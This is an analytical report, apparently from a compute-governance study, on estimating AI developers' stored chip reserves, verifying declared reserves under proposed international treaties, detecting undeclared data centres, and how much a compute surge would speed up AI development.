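The invented developer has received 1,000,000 H100e and has power for 850,000, so the formula gives 150,000 stored. Suppose each total could be wrong by 15 per cent, which is 150,000 for the deliveries and 127,500 for the powered chips. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

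√(150,000² + 127,500²) ≈ 197,000

The result is 150,000 chips, plus or minus 197,000, which gives a range of −47,000 to 347,000. The number of chips in storage can't be negative, so the evidence is consistent with anything from no stored chips to more than twice the true number.

The formula also assumes that the analyst has found every site. Missing one that runs 100,000 H100e would raise the estimated stock from 150,000 to 250,000, though the actual stock would be unchanged. The formula can also underestimate the stock, because cooling equipment shows how many chips a site could run, and some of the racks may still be missing.

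An analyst who mistakes a facility's total power for its IT power can miss a developer's stockpile entirely. A permit or press release may give total power, which includes cooling and at peak is typically 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. For the hypothetical developer, this mistake would produce an estimate of at least 1,020,000 powered H100e, more than it owns.

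The choice of chip matters even more. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or enough newer GB200s to match 1,210 H100s. A 700-megawatt site could hold 480,000 or 850,000 H100 equivalents, depending on the chip. Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were running at Google and Meta from the number each company owned, assuming that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after their sale. It didn't count running chips at either company's sites. For Google, it calculates that 3.42 million of 4.98 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, which leaves 1.56 million that were not. (The range for running chips, 2.6 to 4.6 million, includes the rounder figure of 4 million in its earlier work.) The same subtraction gives about 0.6 million for Meta. Because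 the 1.56 million is what an ordinary delay would produce, it can't be evidence of an unusual stockpile.

Epoch AI's figure for chips awaiting power at CoreWeave has the same limitation, since Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought chips about five weeks before it could run them. Epoch AI puts this stock at 79,000 GPUs, but its totals with and without the stock differ by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100e, so the 79,000 may be a number of H100e.

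Applying an average delay to every chip can give the wrong estimate of how many are running, even when that delay is right for most of them. In an example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, assuming a one-year delay for every chip gives an estimate of 30 per cent running, but the true share is 54 per cent.

### Which data would help most

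The table shows how the estimate for the hypothetical developer would improve with better information.

| Error on deliveries (invented case) | Error on powered chips | Error on stored chips | Range for stored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | ±197,000 | 0–347,000 |
| 15% | 7.5% | ±163,000 | 0–313,000 |
| 7.5% | 15% | ±148,000 | 2,000–298,000 |
| 15% | None | ±150,000 | 0–300,000 |
| None | 15% | ±127,500 | 22,500–277,500 |
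| 5% | 5% | ±66,000 | 84,000–216,000 |
| 3% | 3% | ±39,000 | 111,000–189,000 |

If both percentages are equal at the start, a better count of deliveries helps slightly more than a better count of the other total, because deliveries are the larger total. Perfect knowledge of one total still leaves a wide range, so an analyst has to improve both. In this case, if the two percentages stay equal, the estimate excludes zero only when they fall below about 11 per cent.

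For a real developer, though, site estimates are often off by more than 15 per cent. If all the hypothetical developer's installed chips were at one site, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the powered total anywhere from about 607,000 to 1,190,000 H100e. If the chips were spread over ten equal sites with independent errors, the uncertainty in the total would shrink to about 11 per cent. Errors that affect every site in the same direction, such as a wrong guess about the chips, would not average out. Better site data should therefore be the priority when estimating the reserve of a developer with only a few large campuses.

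Power figures alone give only a rough estimate of a developer's compute. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its fleet, but Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 still runs from 28 per cent below the central estimate to 26 per cent above, partly because the mix of chips is unknown. CoreWeave disclosed its number of GPUs through 2024 and its power in every quarter of 2025, which let Epoch AI estimate CoreWeave's running fleet at 781,000 H100e, plus or minus 3 per cent. That interval may be too narrow, since it assumes CoreWeave bought the same mix of new chips as Nvidia's other customers. But it suggests that chip counts by type, with regular power figures, would improve an estimate more than many additional satellite images.

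### What other signals can show

Satellite images are most useful for dating construction. They show when builders clear the land, close the roof and install the cooling, and an analyst needs those dates to judge whether stored chips could run within 90 days or only within a year. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI noted that two buildings looked finished but had fewer cars parked beside them than the two in full operation, so they were probably still filling up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone and that images provide an independent check. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, so it is not a separate test of the method. Satellite images also cannot show whether a warehouse holds GB300 racks or other goods.

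Electricity use would show how much of a site's capacity is in use. A campus that could draw 800 megawatts but draws 500 may have idle chips, but it may also be missing racks or running jobs that use little power. Chips in storage draw no power, so electricity data would miss them. Outsiders seldom have meter readings for a single site, and the utility's figures may not include power from a developer's own gas turbines.

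Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Comparing that with the power of all working AI data centres would apply the same subtraction worldwide, with the same weakness. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that a facility needs 2.5 times as much power as its chips, but its *FAQ* on chip owners puts the ratio at roughly two, which would lower the total to about 24 gigawatts.

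Company accounts can reveal purchases that satellites miss. Depreciation normally starts only when equipment enters service, so a company whose spending on chips rises much faster than its depreciation may have many chips not yet in use. SpaceX reported that depreciation on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. That increase corresponds to $6.7 billion of hardware in service for a full year if SpaceX writes GPUs off over four years, or $10 billion, about 50% more, if it writes them off over six.

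At about $4 million for a GB300 rack, the hypothetical developer's stored chips would be worth $3.3 billion. That would stand out in a small company's accounts. At Google, which invested about $90 billion in 2025, it would be less than 4 per cent of that year's investment, and Google could easily group it with unfinished buildings in its accounts. Developers that rent their compute have no chips to depreciate, and they pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it.

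Chipmakers' inventories are separate from developers' reserves. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales, but no developer could use those goods until Nvidia delivered them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components notes that Nvidia and AMD report inventory in dollars, so converting it to chips requires more guesswork.

Analysts can use rental prices to estimate how many chips a developer's cloud spending pays for. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's reported cloud bill that the company had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million Epoch derived from power. For the end of 2024, the bill implied 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 derived from power. The two methods differ more for Anthropic, which spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but had about three quarters as much power by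 the end of the year, according to an OpenAI memo to investors. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain part of that gap, but OpenAI also had an interest in how its rival looked to investors.

High prices also suggest that owners are offering few spare chips for rent, but they don't show why. Prices rise when every chip is busy, and they would also rise if several companies put chips into storage.

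Chip sales give a similar but delayed signal. Epoch AI argues that if data centres were unable to absorb new chips for a long period, customers would eventually order fewer, so continued growth in sales is evidence against a severe backlog in the recent past. But buyers can accept more chips than they can install for a while, as Amazon did with its warehoused racks.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A company that advertises for data centre technicians in a particular town probably expects to open a data hall there, and one that seeks engineers to adapt training code to a new type of chip may be preparing to use those chips for AI development. But contractors hire many of the workers under their own names, and one advertisement may be for a single post or fifty. Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared included monitoring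 researchers' employment. Such monitoring might reveal a secret project, but it would not show how many chips the project had.

### Why the use of the chips stays hidden

A chip needs the same building, gives off the same kind of heat and loses value at the same rate whether it trains a model or answers customers. Hourly electricity meter readings come closest to showing which it is doing, because customers send fewer requests at night and the chips serving them then draw less power. A developer that gives its night-time capacity to researchers, as DeepSeek has done, could remove most of that drop.

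Outsiders may not even know which developer uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the campus has 199,000 H100e and marks Google DeepMind as its "speculative" user. Google's cloud business uses about half of the company's AI compute and also runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers. Epoch AI can therefore only place DeepMind's share of Google's total between about a third and two thirds. Its range for Meta's AI laboratory is 33 to 80 per cent of Meta's total.

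Over 90 days, this gap affects a surge estimate more than the size of the stored stock does. Suppose an outsider knew everything about the invented developer except what share of its 800,000 working chips went to development, and could only place that share between one third and two thirds. Diverting half of the customers' chips would then give a 90-day surge ratio between 1.40 and 2.30. If the outsider instead knew the share but not the number of stored chips, the ratio would be between 1.79 and 1.87, because the developer can find power for only 30,000 stored chips in that time. The stored stock becomes important over a year, when the ratio would range from 1.79 with no stored chips to 2.78 with 347,000, all of them installed.

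Financial filings such as Anthropic's S-1 are still the best public evidence on the division, but companies such as Google and Meta can report their AI labs' costs together with those of a much larger business.

### When the owner is the wrong party

The subtraction compares the chips a company received with the chips it can run, so both numbers must refer to the same company. With leased chips they may not, because Epoch AI's ownership estimates credit rented chips to the cloud company. For a tenant such as OpenAI, an analyst can start from the leases instead, but their start dates are often vague. For example, Meta signed several large rental deals in late 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute Meta was renting at the end of that year ranges from nothing to 279,000 H100e.

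Rules for assigning chips to owners can also become outdated. Through 2025 Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google, because Google did not sell them. Then Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected the first gigawatt to contain roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. An analyst using the old rule would count those chips in Google's reserve instead of Anthropic's. Joint ownership causes smaller problems. For example, Epoch AI assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI for simplicity, although outside investors own part of it.

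Resold or smuggled chips can be mistaken for stored ones. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. The formula would count them as a large stockpile.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for official Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. It assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the largest American cloud companies, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian clouds. An estimate based on official sales is therefore probably off by little for a leading American developer, but it could miss most of a Chinese developer's Nvidia chips.

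### Figures a developer could disclose

Four sets of figures, all for the same date, would let an outsider calculate surge capacity without satellites or price models:

- the chips the developer controls, by type, divided into working, installed but idle, and stored, with the end date of the lease for any that it rents;
- the IT power it has free in halls with working cooling and networks, and how much more will open within 90 days and within a year;
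- the average share of chip time over the past quarter that went to development, to customers and to no job at all;
- the share of customers' compute that it could withdraw within seven days and within 90 days, and keep for another 90, without breaking its contracts.

Companies already publish parts of this list. CoreWeave has disclosed its GPU count and power, OpenAI its power, and Anthropic how it divides its spending. No leading developer is known to publish the share of customers' compute it could withdraw, which determines most of the invented developer's 90-day surge. Developers may resist because competitors would learn how much capacity they have and how firmly they are committed to their customers. They could limit the damage by publishing company-wide totals instead of figures for each site, or by reporting one quarter late. Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers unless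 the developer let inspectors check them.

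## Verifying a declared reserve and looking for undeclared chips

An inspector who receives a developer's figures has to check whether the declared chips exist and stay where they are, whether they are off or doing only the declared work, and whether the developer has others. Nuclear inspectors already use most of the methods needed to count chips and keep them in place. Most tools for checking what running chips do are still in development. The search for undeclared chips is the least certain of the three checks, especially if the chips are in storage.

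*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a long halt. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Its drafters acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign it and describe its numbers as best guesses.

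*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with a wider range of possible rules. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

### Counting the declared chips

The draft treaty applies to any group of chips above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to locate every such group in its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send a register to the treaty's inspectorate. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers and the network equipment that connects them. Governments would update it every 90 days. The government must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before chips move, and inspectors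 may watch the move. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

A large data centre could keep its chips on site under the same owner. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The 120-day limit looks optimistic for these smaller clusters, because Scher and colleagues concede that the receiving sites may need more space, and a conventional new hall takes well over a year to build.

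Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a register of this kind in under a year. Inspectors would visit each declared site and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If a share f of the listed racks is missing, the chance that a sample of n racks will reveal it is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the invented developer's 150,000 stored H100e were all GB300s, they would amount to 60,000 chips in 833 racks. If 5 per cent of the racks were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were missing, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. The true odds are slightly better, because inspectors don't check the same rack twice. At ten minutes a rack, six inspectors could check all 833 in about three working days, so they would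 have little reason to sample. Sampling matters more at a running site with a million chips, where inspectors can't easily open the racks.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal is a tag or wire that shows whether anyone has opened a door or cabinet. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

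Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the response time would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away, since the system would have to withstand the best-resourced states. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected such chips to take two to five years. Engineers could instead fit a small secure processor beside each existing chip, but they would first need to know where the chips are. The processor might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

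### Confirming that a reserve is off

The draft treaty requires owners to switch off running hardware if inspectors can't be confident that it does only permitted work. Inspectors or approved devices must then continuously verify that it stays off.

The treaty leaves the procedure to its inspectorate. A plausible procedure, using the measures the treaty lists, would start with a count of the serial numbers. The operator would then cut the power to the racks while an inspector watches the meter on that supply fall to zero. The inspector would seal the racks and the switches that feed them, point cameras at both and leave the meter running. On later visits, inspectors would compare the seals, pictures and meter readings with the register. For chips still in crates, a count, seals and a camera may be enough, because the chips aren't connected to power.

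Sealed racks need their own power supply and meter so that their power draw is easy to detect. The hypothetical developer's 833 racks would draw up to 118 megawatts if they were all running. Even eight of them would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which would stand out on a supply that should carry nothing. If the racks shared a supply with 850,000 H100e of similar chips at work, the same 1.1 megawatts would be less than 0.2 per cent of the load, well within ordinary variation.

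A running chip is harder to check than one without power because inspectors can learn little about its job from its power draw and temperature. They would need to know which model the chip is running, on what data and for whom, and the developer has good reasons to keep all of that secret. A chip without power is not running a job, and its working memory is empty. The owner can also remove any drives that hold code or customers' data before the inspectors arrive.

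Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the dependable last resort when other checks leave doubt, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But an inspection shows only that the chips were off at the time of the visit. Racks left in a powered hall could restart within hours or days, so the monitoring has to be continuous.

### Checking what running chips do

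Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One uses security features inside the chips to log what they run. Two use separate devices, either taps that record the data passing between chips or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

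The layers based on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical layers could eventually be much more precise. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified, yet they expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

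In compute accounting, a common approach, inspectors subtract the chip-hours they can account for from the total the chips could have worked, then check whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden run. The hypothetical developer's 450,000 H100e that serve customers could work for 972 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of that time, 48.6 million chip-hours would remain. Scher and colleagues assume an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, the remaining hours could supply about 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the Grok 4 run. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.97 per cent of the time. If the same chips were off and under seal, there would be no working hours to account for.

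Re-running declared work is one way to account for those hours. The developer gives inspectors the code and data for a short stretch of work, with copies of the model saved at the start and end of that stretch. The inspectors repeat the work on another cluster and check that they get the same result. Both sides have to trust that cluster, because it will hold the developer's secrets. Engineers still have to build clusters that two rival states would trust, and deal with the small differences that can appear when a model runs the same task twice.

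A simpler option is to restrict the network. Slow cables can leave a group of chips able to run inference but unable to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. The restriction wouldn't show whether the inference is for customers or for the developer's own researchers.

The table shows how ready each measure is, based mainly on the judgements of Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues.

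| Measure | What it helps confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number register and inspections | Declared chips exist and are at the declared site | Under a year, if governments agree |
| Seals and cameras | Chips stay in place and sealed racks stay off | Routine in nuclear inspections; needs adapting |
| Power meters | Whether chips are running | Ready for this use, but unproven for telling jobs apart |
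| Location reports from chips | Chips stay in place | Two years or more |
| Network taps and re-running declared work | Running chips do the declared work | Needs research, devices and trusted clusters |
| Logs kept inside chips | Running chips do the declared work | Security against states unproven; may need new chips |
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for older ones |
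| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All of the above | Available; reliability unclear |

### Looking for other chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as violations require less compute. The eight proposals they compared focus more on monitored sites than on finding existing chips or tracking new ones.

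New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three firms supply the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

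*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar records, with a global register, a documented chain of custody and identity checks on buyers. Both proposals would also limit chip production. Under the draft treaty, the coalition could cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips to shorten the time it needs after withdrawing.

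If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But that search would cover millions of chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the remainder may not be negligible.

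Physical detection can find some of the sites that records miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most running sites of at least about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so detection is much less reliable. Electricity records can show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, so someone has to visit to find out.

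Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the threshold rests on a single open study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The result shows that sites above 10 megawatts can be detected, but intelligence agencies or other well-funded searchers may be able to find smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024. They thought a search for data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they preferred to track the chips.

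These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The table compares how detectable a site of each size is with how quickly it could complete a run, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Size of running site, H100e | Approximate power | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
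|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less reliable | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Unlikely from outside | 117 days | 160 years |

A site too small to detect reliably could therefore break the draft treaty's limit within days or weeks, but it could not match the largest known training run quickly enough to be useful. That will change as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a 10,000 H100e site could reach the capability of today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three weeks instead of 1.6 years. This is partly why the treaty restricts research into training methods.

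Newer chips also do more work for each unit of heat. Ten megawatts at the racks can run about 12,700 H100e of GB300s, and later chips will raise that number. Because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing power, the limit in megawatts will probably stay valid longer than the one in H100e.

### How much warning stored chips give

Stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so the 10-megawatt threshold doesn't apply to a stockpile. Investigators have to find stored chips through factory and sales records, with help from whistleblowers, interviews and inspections of suspected sites. If a stock is missing from the records and nobody talks, there may be no sign of it until its owner starts to use it.

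That might leave enough time to respond, because stored chips can't train anything until someone installs them. The warning lasts from the moment the other party confirms the activity to the moment the forbidden work is finished:

warning = installation time after the first signal + time to do the work − time to notice and confirm

Suppose the hypothetical developer uses its 150,000 stored H100e for a forbidden run as large as Grok 4's. The run takes 39 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, or 97 days at 40 per cent MFU, measured against an H100's 16-bit peak. Moving the racks out of a warehouse adds at least 19 days, the time Colossus took from its first rack to the start of training. Assume also that inspectors notice a broken seal within a day, and that intelligence agencies take 30 days to notice and confirm activity at an undeclared site. The 30 days is an assumption because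 no public figure exists.

| Where the stored chips are (invented case) | First signal | Warning, fast run | Warning, slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, sealed in a warehouse | Broken seal or unapproved move | 57 days | 115 days |
| Declared, sealed in a powered hall | Broken seal | 38 days | 96 days |
| Undeclared, powered hall ready | Electricity use and heat | 9 days | 67 days |
| Undeclared, hall not yet built | Construction | Probably months | Probably months |

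The nine-day result may be too pessimistic. A hall for these chips would need 118 megawatts at the racks, and satellites could see its cooling equipment and substation before any chip was running. A data centre that looked finished but used almost no electricity would also raise suspicion. For a large stockpile, the hall may therefore give earlier warning than the chips, unless the hall already has a declared purpose.

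A treaty can also increase warning time by restricting where stored chips are kept. In the example, keeping them in a warehouse instead of a powered hall adds 19 days of warning, and probably more, because filling a large hall takes longer than starting the first racks. This restriction burdens the owner little while the chips are off.

Monitoring after activation could not prevent a breach of the draft treaty's own threshold, because the hypothetical stockpile could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. Inspectors would need to intervene when someone broke a seal or moved a rack, or the treaty would have to rely on penalties afterwards. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give far more warning. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models,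 and they expect strong verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning.

### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

Companies worry that inspectors would learn their methods, and armed forces don't want foreigners in their data centres. To verify chips in use, Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides examine beforehand and analysis that keeps models, data and code confidential. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though its drafters admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

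A sealed reserve raises fewer problems of this kind, because inspectors need to learn only the number, type and location of the chips. Even this information is sensitive, because other states could more easily disable chips gathered at known sites. Scher and colleagues consider that an advantage, since the threat would discourage violations, but a government that has to disclose its sites may disagree.

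Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in *AI 2040* against objections about cost and surveillance. *AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. The post compares this with American rules for addictive medicines, which require much the same of factories and pharmacies, and notes that a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14.

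The author's rough guess is that chip prices would rise by a few per cent, while the regulatory burden would go from about average for an American industry to heavier than in 95 per cent of American industries. The author, who prescribes the medicines used in the comparison, describes their paperwork as extremely burdensome and says it sometimes contributes to crippling shortages.

Inspecting sealed chips would cost little compared with keeping them off. The hypothetical developer's 833 racks lose about $670 million in value each year if it writes them off over five years, whether or not anyone inspects them. For comparison, the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. A developer would accept the cost of keeping its chips off only under an agreement it expected its rivals to follow.

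States have accepted intrusive inspections before. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect designated sites for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show that governments can agree to inspections, but not that inspections would work for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis both sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

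A government could avoid foreign inspectors by checking its own companies and publishing the results, but the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. With foreign inspectors, the risk is that whoever controls the checks gains power over everyone's computing. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as switching off another country's chips.

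### Steps taken in 2026

The United States has adopted rules that cover part of the supply chain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced them in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identity much as banks do, show that those customers verify their own customers, and certify the physical security of the sites. A third-party laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no more powerful than their makers report.

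Such records would help investigators trace exported chips to their buyers. However, the rules as the blog describes them don't require anyone to recount the chips after delivery or report whether they are running. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits, but an auditor can examine a model without counting its developer's chips.

The broader rules in *AI 2040* remain a proposal, and the scenario predicts that governments won't seriously consider them before 2028 or 2029. A developer could act sooner by inviting an independent auditor to count and seal its stored chips. No leading developer is known to have done so.

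## How much faster development goes with more compute

An exact count of the chips a developer could add would still not show how much sooner it would have a better model. The usual way to connect the two is a power law:

pace after the surge ÷ pace before it = R^ε

Here R is the surge ratio and ε is the research elasticity. Doubling compute would double the pace of development if ε were 1 and leave it unchanged if ε were 0. Nobody has measured ε well, so forecasts rely on assumptions about its value.

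### Two published figures

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) again assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which means that ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the pace. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research group Forethought, reports a higher estimate from the AI Futures Project, in which every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves them. This estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7.

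| Surge of the invented developer | Surge ratio | Pace at 0.5 | Pace at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days to start | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 90 days to start | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 1 year to start | 2.21 | 1.49 | 1.74 |

If the developer kept up the middle surge for 90 days, it would do 123 days' worth of normal research at the lower elasticity and 139 at the higher one, a gain of 33 to 49 days.

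That lead shrinks after the surge ends. In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, a developer that held a ratio of 1.87 for the first three months would be about 30 days ahead when it stopped, but would reach the end only 13 days early. Ordinary growth in compute speeds up later research, so the same amount of progress takes fewer days. If the developer instead surged from month 15 to the end, it would finish about 23 days early.

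Both figures are guesses about a period when AI does much of the research, so timing doesn't explain the difference between them.

### What spending says about the present

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result from economics to infer elasticities from spending. A company that minimises the cost of its research will spend on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. If it spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, then one per cent more compute should raise its research effort by about two thirds of a per cent.

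Two thirds is a reasonable guess for the elasticity of development speed with respect to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay, which implies a compute share of about two thirds if the rest went on compute. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) also arrives at a compute elasticity of about 0.67.

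A given percentage increase in effort raises the pace by a smaller percentage, though, because teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If one per cent more effort raised the pace by 0.7 per cent, the research elasticity would be 0.67 × 0.7, or 0.47, which is close to Gan's value. The 0.7 is only an illustration.

Spending shares also reflect managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. In a shortage, managers may be unable to buy as much compute as they want. Their spending would then understate the value of extra compute to them, and a surge would be worth more than calculated.

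Besides speeding up research, a surge in compute can be used to train a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests of AI models. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which training compute grows, so a run with ten times the compute would be expected to gain about 15 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

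If the invented developer's final training runs take a tenth of its development compute, about the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, they use 35,000 H100e on average, or 12.8 million chip-days a year. The 90-day surge supplies 27 million chip-days. If the developer put all of the surge and a normal year's allotment into one run, it could train with about three times the usual compute and gain about 7 points. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that every chip could take part in the run, when weak connections between customers' machines would keep many out. It is also optimistic because the models behind the 6.5 figure differed in their data and methods as well as their compute.

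### What holds the gain down

Some of the work takes as long with 655,000 H100e as with 350,000. The steps of a training run must happen in order, because each starts from the model the last one produced. More chips let the developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, extra text improves each step very little. For example, a hypothetical run of 30 trillion tokens at 15 million per step needs 2 million steps, which take 46 days at two seconds each. Once the steps can't get any shorter, extra chips don't help.

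Reinforcement learning has its own minimum training time. If an agent needs ten hours to attempt a long task, and the developer wants 50 rounds of attempts with an update after each, training takes about three weeks, no matter how many attempts run in parallel.

Experiments depend on earlier results in much the same way. Suppose researchers test seven ideas in each round, each idea has a 10 per cent chance of working, and the next round can build on only one success. Each round then has a 52 per cent chance that at least one idea works. Testing 13 ideas per round takes 1.86 times the compute and raises that chance to 75 per cent, so the team progresses 43 per cent faster, for an elasticity of about 0.58. This toy example happens to fall between the two published figures, and it shows why an elasticity below 1 is plausible even when no chip sits idle.

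Data may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that developers have improved their models largely by filtering text better and paying for better training material. Developers can use surge compute to generate synthetic data immediately. New training environments, which are simulated tasks for training models, take longer because people have to design them and check that a model can't score highly without doing the task.

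A much larger run also tends to expose new faults. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI's engineers said they had tracked down a bug in a basic summing function only while the GPT-4.5 run was under way. The bug was on a rarely used path through the code and had caused several problems that looked unrelated. Epoch AI notes that developers have a technical reason to scale up in stages, because they want to know how well a method works with more compute before they commit to a far larger run.

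Researchers' attention also limits the gain. If the hypothetical developer had 1,000 researchers, a 90-day surge would raise each one's share of compute from 350 to 655 H100e. They could run last month's experiments at twice the size with little extra thought, but would need much more to come up with twice as many good experiments.

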